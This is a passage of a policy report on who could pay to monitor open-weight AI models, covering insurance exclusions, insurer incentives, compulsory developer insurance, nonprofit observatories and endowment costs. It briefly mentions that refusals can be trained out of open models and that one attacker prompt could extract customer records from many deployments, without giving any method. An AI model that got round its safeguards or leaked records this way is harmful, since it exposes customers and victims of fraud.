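The institute estimates that the improvements carmakers made in response to its tests saved 48,352 lives over the same period. *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) compares death rates in cars rated good with those in cars rated lower, then calculates how many more people would have died if the share of good cars had never risen. The exact number is uncertain because the study accounts for seat belt use but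 not for drivers' ages or the weight of the cars, and because federal standards were also making cars safer during those years. But earlier studies that did make such adjustments also found a lower risk of death in better-rated cars.

Nuclear insurers inspect their clients directly. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires owners of American nuclear plants to carry liability insurance. The amount is currently $500 million for each site, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the policies. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, the operators of all the large reactors must contribute, which brings the total available to more than $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run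 their plants.

The pool's engineers visit plants, use what they find to set premiums, and recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes this work as a supplement to inspections by the NRC and by the industry's own safety body. The pool had 22 member companies in 2020 and earned $55.6 million in premiums, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Order Adopting Report of Examination* (2022). Its administrative expenses were $5.3 million, and the inspections probably cost no more than that.

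The pool influences operators mainly through price. The inspector general's office at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, found that the utility had left two of the insurers' 2015 recommendations undone for years, which had probably affected its premiums. Managers agreed to finish the work after the office raised the matter.

Nuclear insurers paid out about $522 million from 1957 to 2018, including $71 million for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to the NRC. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) presents evidence that insurance premiums are related to measures of safety at American plants. However, federal inspectors were visiting the same plants and had much stronger powers, so it is hard to tell how much of the good safety record is due to the insurers.

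Both programs had an advantage over a monitor of open models because carmakers and reactor owners are easy to find. The US had 56 sites with large reactors in 2020, but nobody has a list of everyone running a copy of GLM-5.3. Ratings could also backfire. A poor crash rating puts off car buyers, but a criminal might choose a model because a test found its safeguards weak.

### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

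The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy wording that much of the American insurance industry uses. In January 2026 it introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to commercial general liability policies, which protect a business if it injures someone or damages their property. One exclusion, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as those from advertising, when they arise from generative AI.

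Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, a lawyer says in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August.

The wording of the new exclusions leaves room for argument. If a builder asks a chatbot where to drill and hits a gas pipe, the insurer might say the damage arose from AI, while the builder might say it arose from the drilling. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects the exclusions to lead to disputes over coverage.

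ISO's definition of generative AI covers any model that learns from data and can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. It doesn't distinguish between open and closed weights. A business whose liability policy has ISO's generative AI exclusion therefore gets no better cover for choosing a carefully tested open model over a derivative without safeguards. The insurer also has little reason to test either model, because it won't pay for the harm they cause.

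Other policies may still cover some losses. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) says cyber or property insurance might cover losses when an AI failure at a logistics company disrupts its customers' supply chains. Some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their policies while American ones focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

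A few specialists sell insurance designed for AI. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), links its cover to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which gives businesses a reason to have their agents audited. But an audit of one company's customer service agent reveals little about what someone else can do with the same open model after removing its safeguards.

In August, Rosanes reported that no "admitted" product was available to replace the coverage that ISO's exclusions remove. Admitted insurers hold a license in the state and normally file their policy wording with its regulator. Specialist insurers can sell outside that system under lighter rules. The public often can't read their terms, so it is hard to find out whether any charge more for open-weight models or refuse to cover them.

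Insurers could also fund monitoring by buying data from others. Erin Kenneally said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to set prices, so she has an interest in describing the problem this way. Still, a monitor with good data on open models might be able to sell it to insurers that want to offer cover but don't know what to charge.

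### Who holds the policy

A business that downloads an open model for free usually has no supplier to carry insurance or accept some responsibility in a contract, as a company selling access to a closed model might. The open model's developer may have its own liability insurance, but it hasn't sold the business anything and may not know the business exists. The natural policyholder is therefore the company that deploys the model, such as a bank that uses it to answer customers' questions.

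Insurers can get information that other monitors lack. They can ask on the application form which model a business runs and where it got the file. CAISI can't require businesses to say this, and congressional investigators struggled to trace American companies' use of Chinese open models. Insurers can also require a client to keep logs and hand over the relevant ones when it makes a claim, though a criminal running a private copy would never agree to this.

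But insurers will mostly monitor the models that cause losses for their clients. Suppose an insurer has 5,000 clients that use the same open model. Each client has a 1% chance per year of making a $200,000 claim, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. Now suppose a few hundred people use a derivative of another model for fraud that costs uninsured victims $20 million a year. The table assumes that monitoring would lead to warnings or fixes that prevent some of the harm.

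| | Popular base model | Harmful derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Clients using it | 5,000 | 0 |
| Expected harm a year | $10 million, all insured | $20 million, none insured |
| Cost of monitoring | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Share of harm prevented | 20% | 50% |
| Insurer's saving on claims | $2 million | $0 |
| Insurer's result after costs | $1 million gain | $100,000 loss |
| Net benefit to everyone | $1 million | $9.9 million |

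The insurer would pay to monitor the base model and ignore the derivative, even though monitoring the derivative would do almost ten times as much good. People who use a model for fraud won't buy a policy, and liability insurance generally doesn't cover deliberate crimes.

The result changes if the victims have insurance. The insurer would break even on monitoring the derivative if it covered 1% of the harm that monitoring could prevent. Companies that sell cyber insurance to hospitals therefore have a reason to care about models that help attackers, even if no hospital uses those models. They would probably spend much of their money getting hospitals to fix their software, since that also protects against attackers who use other models. Insurers have much less reason to look for models that produce sexual images of children or of people who never consented, because the victims rarely have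 insurance that would pay.

Competition can also stop insurers from monitoring a popular model. If five insurers each had 1,000 of the 5,000 clients, each would save $400,000 from monitoring that cost $1 million. None would pay for it alone, but all would gain if they each paid $200,000. Car insurers solved this problem by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). AI insurers could do the same, but they may not collect enough in premiums yet. If they spent 1% of their AI premiums on shared monitoring, they would need $1.37 billion in annual premiums to raise $13.7 million a year.

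### One fault, 5,000 claims

The calculation for the base model assumes that clients have accidents independently. In that case, the insurer could expect about 50 claims a year and would very rarely pay more than $15 million. But all 5,000 clients run the same weights, so a prompt that an attacker uses to make one company's model reveal customer records may also work on the others.

Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance each year of a fault that hits every client at once. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It would have to hold or borrow enough money to survive the bad year, which could make the insurance too expensive to sell.

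Correlated losses therefore give the insurer good reason either to monitor a popular model or to exclude it from coverage. Exclusion is cheaper than monitoring and removes the insurer's risk entirely. As a compromise, the insurer could cap its payout for any single fault at, say, $50 million. But that would reduce its expected cost to $500,000 a year, so spending $1 million on monitoring would no longer be worthwhile, even if it prevented every fault. Clients would bear the remaining losses, so some of them might pay for monitoring themselves.

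Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem, with few reactors, little accident data and potentially enormous losses. They pooled their money, and the law capped what they and the operators could owe. AI risks would be harder to pool. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and their clients may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. With open models, they could also disagree about which model was involved.

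Open weights have one advantage for insurers. A downloaded model stays the same until the client changes it, so an insurer can test that exact file and specify it in the policy, whereas a closed model's developer can change it overnight without asking the businesses that use it. However, each client has to install any fix to a downloaded model itself, and some will forget.

### What happens to a bad result

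An insurer that finds a serious fault in a model can require its clients to stop using it, install a corrected version or add a filter. If a client refuses, the insurer can raise its premium, decline to renew its policy, or reject its claims if it has broken the policy's terms. For a business that needs insurance, these penalties may matter more than a warning from CAISI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes research suggesting that thorough records of how a company manages its risks can make insurance easier to get, so some clients might start keeping such records before an insurer asks for them.

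An insurer can influence only its clients. It can't order Hugging Face to remove a derivative model or make a developer in another country answer its questions. Even if it persuades all its clients to drop a dangerous derivative, everyone else can still download it.

Insurers may also keep what they learn to themselves. An insurer that knows which models cause the most claims can offer lower prices to safer clients and leave riskier ones to its competitors. Publishing the data would help those competitors and might anger clients whose accidents it described.

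IIHS handles this by publishing crash ratings but reserving some of its data for members. Its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects claims data from insurers that write about 85% of US private car liability premiums. AI insurers could build a similar database that recorded which model was involved in each claim, with clients' names removed. The database would be more useful to the public if the insurers also published yearly totals for each widely used model. State regulators could require them to publish these totals, but would have to protect small clients that others might recognize.

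### If the law made developers insure

Advocates of insurance as a form of AI regulation mostly want to insure developers, and they agree that the market won't do this well by itself. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that AI companies have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe because they couldn't pay for all the damage. If a company with $10 billion causes $100 billion in harm, other people bear most of the cost. Trout also expects the companies that build the most powerful systems fastest to underestimate the danger most. Compulsory insurance would make them pay for some of that danger in advance.

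Trout works at AIUC, which could gain from laws that encourage AI insurance, although the company didn't fund the research. The article recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, a single specialist insurer that they own together. A developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because that insurer might be too lenient.

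This arrangement answers several of the objections. Developers would have to buy cover for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and a single insurer wouldn't have to worry about competitors benefiting from its research. Because one accident might ruin it, the insurer would have to model the risks in advance instead of waiting for years of claims data. Insurers already do this for hurricanes and terrorism. Trout admits that insurers struggle with dangers nobody has thought of, and that they sometimes help clients hide damaging information or avoid being sued instead of preventing harm. Clearer and stricter liability should make such tactics less worthwhile.

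*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes what that liability could look like, using nuclear power as a model. Developers would have to pay for AI catastrophes, and for some near misses, even if nobody could prove they were careless. The law would cap the amount and make the developer the only liable party.

The biggest change for open models would be requiring an insurer to pay for harm to strangers. The insurer would then have a reason to look for derivatives that could cause a catastrophe, including ones that none of its other clients used. But the $20 million fraud in the earlier example would probably be too small to count, as would most cases of fake intimate images.

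Making only the developer liable also suits open models badly, because the developer doesn't control what other people do with the model, whereas a nuclear operator controls its reactor. If someone retrained the model to attack hospitals and caused a disaster, the original developer would have to pay for the damage. The law could let the developer's insurer recover money from that person, but many people who modify models have little money or are hard to find.

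The developer's insurer might also decide that the cheapest precaution is not to publish the weights. That could be sensible for an exceptionally dangerous model. But if insurers demanded it routinely, people would lose many useful open models, and the best remaining ones might come from foreign developers that ignored the requirement.

Governments could instead require large businesses that deploy AI to carry insurance, as they do with drivers. This would be easier to enforce, because businesses such as banks and hospitals can be located and already deal with regulators. It would also give insurers more premium income to spend on testing popular models, as long as the law stopped them from excluding the most important risks. People who use modified models to commit crimes would still not buy insurance, so someone else would have to pay to look for those models.

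## Philanthropic and nonprofit observatories

A foundation can pay for work that no insurer, hub or developer has a commercial reason to do, such as looking for modified models that hurt people who will never buy insurance. Nonprofits already do some of this work by measuring what open models can do and how often people download them, and they usually publish their findings. Keeping the work going for a decade is harder because donors tend to give grants for a few years and then hope somebody else will take over.

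### Who already tracks open models

Epoch AI, which tested GLM-5.3 twice in the autumn of 2026, is a research nonprofit that collects data on AI models, chips and data centers. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the index to compare open and closed models. On September 1, the best open model was five points behind the best closed one. Epoch puts the average gap at eight points, or about four months, but it estimates a gap of six to seven months for hacking, so a single figure can mislead.

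Epoch lets anyone reuse its data, which allowed Mozilla to build a recurring report on it. The data would therefore remain available if Epoch closed, but someone else would have to update it.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes five years of Hugging Face downloads and introduces a public dashboard. Concordia AI, based in Beijing according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its launch summary, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, says the platform covers models from 15 leading developers.

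| Observatory | Money | What it measures | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mainly grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), including nearly $7 million in 2023; some paid work for AI companies | Abilities of open and closed models, computing power, chips | Frequent; still publishing in November 2026 |
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | Staff time from Hugging Face, MIT and other institutions | Downloads, developers, model size, access to training data | Detailed data end in August 2025; dashboard uses public counts |
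| Concordia AI's platform | Launch summary names no funder or budget | Hacking, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Periodic reports; latest known update in August 2026 |

Concordia gives each model a capability score, a safety score and an overall risk index. In its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index had risen over the previous year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Open and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety, although the most capable models were mostly closed and open models scored notably lower on biology.

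The similar safety scores are less reassuring than they look because they depend partly on refusals, which people can train out of an open model. The capability score better indicates what an attacker could do with such a model.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. On one set of harmful biology questions, 40% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, but only 15% did on another set. To follow a trend, a monitor has to keep using the same tests or rerun old models whenever it changes them. Concordia launched version 2.0 of its platform on July 19, 2026, and reported on August 12 that risk indices had risen severalfold, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Anyone comparing those figures with 2025 needs to know how much of the rise came from the new version.

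Concordia published its report on the first quarter of 2026 on May 29, two months after the quarter ended. That is soon enough for a study of trends but slow for a warning. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after Concordia's August update, so a hospital that relied on the platform would have had to wait for the next update.

Companies publish trackers too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by mid-November 2026, and the company promises to publish every result. It keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Commercial income may be steadier than grants, but Gray Swan's customers include AI developers whose models it scores.

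### What the download history shows

Hugging Face publishes each model's downloads for only the past 30 days, so Longpre and colleagues needed the company's internal logs. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face. The team collected weekly figures from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 models, out of 1.88 million on the site, accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

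They also paid people to record how the 200 most downloaded models of each week were built and licensed. These 2,875 models made up about half of all downloads.

| | 2022 or earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of downloads: models from companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Share of downloads: models from unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Share of downloads: models with training data available | 79.3% | 39.8% |
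| Share of downloads: quantized models | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Average size of a downloaded model | 215 million parameters | 20.8 billion parameters |

Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American models for 15.8%, the first time China had led. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 14%. Together the two countries had only about a third of these downloads, and most of the rest went to models from unaffiliated users and international or online groups. A monitor that watched only each country's leading developers would therefore miss most downloads.

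A nonprofit observatory could learn a lot by watching the accounts that repackage other people's models. Three of these accounts, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together had more than 22% of recent downloads. The largest had 16.4%, compared with DeepSeek's 9.6%. If the observatory found a serious fault in a popular model, a warning from these three accounts might reach more users than one from the original developer.

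These accounts can disappear from the figures when downloads of a derivative are credited to the original model, as Longpre and colleagues do for some of their results. A monitor would need that count to see how far a fault in the original might have spread, but it would also need the downloads for each account to see who could warn the users.

The average size in the table is also misleading on its own, because a few very large models pull it up. The median model downloaded in 2025 had only 406 million parameters. Far fewer people probably run the most capable open models than total downloads suggest. Merged models, which are especially hard to trace, fell from 3.8% of downloads in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025, which makes a monitor's job slightly easier.

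Automatic downloads still distort download counts. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, routinely fetches an old Meta model called OPT-125M to test itself. To reduce this effect, Longpre and colleagues often count only downloads from a model's first year. This is a sensible way to measure popularity, but it misses new downloads of a three-year-old model, which a criminal can still use.

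The dataset has a bigger gap for anyone interested in safety: it includes only models that were still public when the team collected it, so it leaves out every model Hugging Face had removed. The live dashboard also relies on public counts, which are less precise than the internal logs. Repeating the full study would require Hugging Face's cooperation again, and Nvidia will have a say in that once it completes its purchase of the company.

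### Three organizations that lost their support

The Stanford Internet Observatory studied abuse of online platforms, and some of its work was very close to monitoring open models. In December 2023, it reported that LAION-5B, a public list of billions of image links, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used the list to train open image models such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German nonprofit that published the list, took it offline.

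The Stanford Internet Observatory began in 2019 with $5 million from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. Its research on false claims about elections and vaccines made it a political target. In 2023, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford, and a conservative legal group sued the university and its researchers, accusing them of helping the government censor people. Stanford reportedly spent millions of dollars on lawyers.

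The observatory's founding director left his post that November, and in 2024 Stanford did not renew the research director's contract. By June only a few staff remained. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said that the child safety work would continue under new leadership. But it also said that the founding grants would soon run out.

The Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet for infected and vulnerable computers and sends free daily reports to thousands of network owners and to national cybersecurity teams. Cisco had been its main sponsor for about 15 years and housed its servers. In early 2020, Cisco said it would end its support, so Shadowserver had to move its data center by late May. It needed about $400,000 within weeks and another $1.7 million to get through the year.

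Shadowserver raised enough money to move. The security company Trend Micro promised $600,000 over three years, and other donors included the antivirus company Avast and the Internet Society, a nonprofit. Shadowserver later set up an alliance of paying partners and took on government-funded projects, so it no longer depended on one company.

The CVE program assigns a standard number to each publicly known software flaw, so that security teams and their software can tell which flaw a warning concerns. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs it under a contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the program's board that the contract would expire the next day. CISA extended it for 11 months before it lapsed. Some board members then announced a CVE Foundation, which they hoped would attract a wider range of funders.

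If Shadowserver or CVE had shut down, their users would have noticed almost immediately. Network owners would have stopped receiving daily reports, and security teams around the world would have had no shared source of new CVE numbers. This gave sponsors and officials a reason to act within days or weeks. But readers of the Stanford observatory's reports could manage without the next one, at least for a while.

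Being indispensable helps an organization get rescued, but it does not keep the organization from needing rescue again. Shadowserver reduced that risk by finding many funders, whereas the CVE extension kept the program dependent on the same agency. More than 400 organizations helped assign CVE numbers, but this gave the program little protection because one contract paid for the central work.

Three cases can't prove a general rule, and the Stanford observatory faced a political attack that the other two did not. Its experience may still be the most relevant, because open models have become a political subject too. A monitor that found an American model more dangerous than a Chinese one could expect angry letters from Congress. A university that housed the monitor would have to decide how much trouble to accept on its behalf.

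Existing observatories mostly publish reports, indices and charts, which are useful but easy to do without. A monitor would be harder to abandon if it also published a daily list of dangerous derivatives that security software could check automatically, like the Internet Watch Foundation's lists. A public list would need care, since it could also help people find the models.

### Donors, companies and lawsuits

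Epoch's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which could gain from evidence that open models are dangerous. There is no sign that this connection has affected Epoch's results, and others can check them fairly easily because Epoch's data are freely available.

Donors have more influence over which questions get asked. Coefficient Giving has long worried about AI causing a catastrophe, and Concordia's four risk areas suggest similar priorities. None of the four covers fake intimate images or the modified image models used to make them. Those models harm people now, but someone who wanted to monitor them would probably need a different kind of donor, such as a child-protection charity.

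Money from AI companies causes more obvious problems. OpenAI paid Epoch to create FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems for testing AI. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing the funding until about the time OpenAI announced a high score on the test in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch kept some back and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the ones it had. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open. A monitor could avoid this particular mistake by refusing any contract that stops it from naming its funder.

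Concordia has a different conflict, because it works with developers whose safety it might have to criticize. Three of the eight contributors to the guide on open models that Concordia published in November 2026 were Z.ai employees. In the guide, Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of how a developer can choose a suitable way to release a model. The cooperation probably helps Concordia understand how Chinese companies make these decisions, but it also makes it harder to present Concordia's platform as an outside judge of Z.ai.

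A company's foundation isn't necessarily more independent than the company. The OpenAI Foundation announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. It could easily afford to fund an observatory, but much of its wealth is a stake in OpenAI, so it would lose money if the observatory's findings reduced OpenAI's value.

Nonprofits can download and test open weights without permission, as CAISI does, but they have no power to demand download logs, lists of removed models or incident reports. American law also gives researchers no general permission to possess images of child sexual abuse, so the Stanford team compared image hashes with those of known material and had a Canadian child-protection center confirm matches.

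Even accurate research can lead to an expensive lawsuit. In July 2023, the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. Although the group won at that stage, it needed lawyers for eight months. A small observatory should therefore buy legal insurance and set money aside before it publishes its first critical report.

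### A foundation alongside NIST

The NIST Foundation, which could raise private money for work alongside CAISI, depends on the EPIC Act. Lawmakers introduced the bill in the previous Congress and again in the current one. If it doesn't pass by early January, they will have to introduce it a third time.

IFP envisions the foundation supporting fellowships and industry partnerships, but tracking derivatives could also be a suitable project. The foundation could pay an outside team, which could start without waiting for CAISI's budget to change. It could also fund tools for CAISI, UK AISI and university researchers to share.

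The main danger is that companies might pay for the research they want. The National Institutes of Health has a similar foundation, and five alcohol companies pledged $67.7 million through it for a trial of whether moderate drinking is good for the heart. Using the foundation did not keep the donors separate from the agency's staff. In 2018, the agency canceled the trial after finding that its staff had courted the industry for money and that their contact with companies might have biased the design.

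AI companies would have similar reasons to prefer some projects to others. A developer of closed models might offer to pay for tests of Chinese open models, while Nvidia might prefer a study of their benefits. The foundation could limit donors' influence by putting corporate gifts into a common fund, publishing every donor and amount, and having people with no ties to the donors choose the projects. It would probably raise less money, but its results would be more believable.

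Private funding for more work inside CAISI would also do little for independence, because the White House could still decide what CAISI published. The money would be better spent on an outside monitor whose contract let it publish without approval. CAISI could receive the findings a few days early and use them to warn other agencies.

### How large an endowment would need to be

An endowment is a fund that an organization invests and draws on to pay its expenses, ideally without ever using it up. Suppose an observatory employs eight specialists and one support worker. At IFP's rate of $350,000 each, which is too high for most support work, they would cost $3.15 million a year. IFP adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for outside contracts and 8% of it for computing, which brings the budget to about $4.1 million. Another $400,000 for lawyers and insurance makes it $4.5 million.

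Eight specialists could test major releases and examine the most worrying derivatives, but checking every new uncensored model on Hugging Face would keep more than two of them busy full time.

The size of the endowment an observatory needs depends on the percentage it withdraws each year. American universities often withdraw between 4% and 5%, and a more cautious organization might withdraw 3%.

| Annual budget | At 3% | At 4% | At 5% |
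|---|---|---|---|
| $4.5 million, modest observatory | $150 million | $112.5 million | $90 million |
| $13.7 million, IFP's figure for monitoring at CAISI | $457 million | $343 million | $274 million |

If the modest observatory withdrew 4% of its endowment each year, it would need an endowment of $112.5 million, which is less than 1% of what Nvidia agreed to pay for Hugging Face. Few donors give that much to a new organization, and it might not be enough. If the investments earned 6% a year while the observatory's costs rose by 5%, a 4% withdrawal would cover only about three-quarters of the budget after ten years. A 20% fall in the stock market could force the observatory to cut $900,000 from its annual budget, which is more than the cost of two specialists.

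A donor can't take back an endowment. An AI company that had already paid the whole sum could complain about a harsh report, but it couldn't withdraw the money. Corporate funding would then be much less of a threat to the observatory's independence, provided the company had no seat on the board and no say in choosing its members.

A fund meant to be spent over ten years would cost much less than a permanent endowment. If its investments earned 3% a year after inflation in the observatory's costs, about $40 million would pay for the decade. The staff would have time to build a useful record and find other funders, and no single donor could end the work after a bad year. Most donors would probably agree to this more readily than to a permanent endowment, since it is hard to know what kind of monitoring open models will need in 2037.
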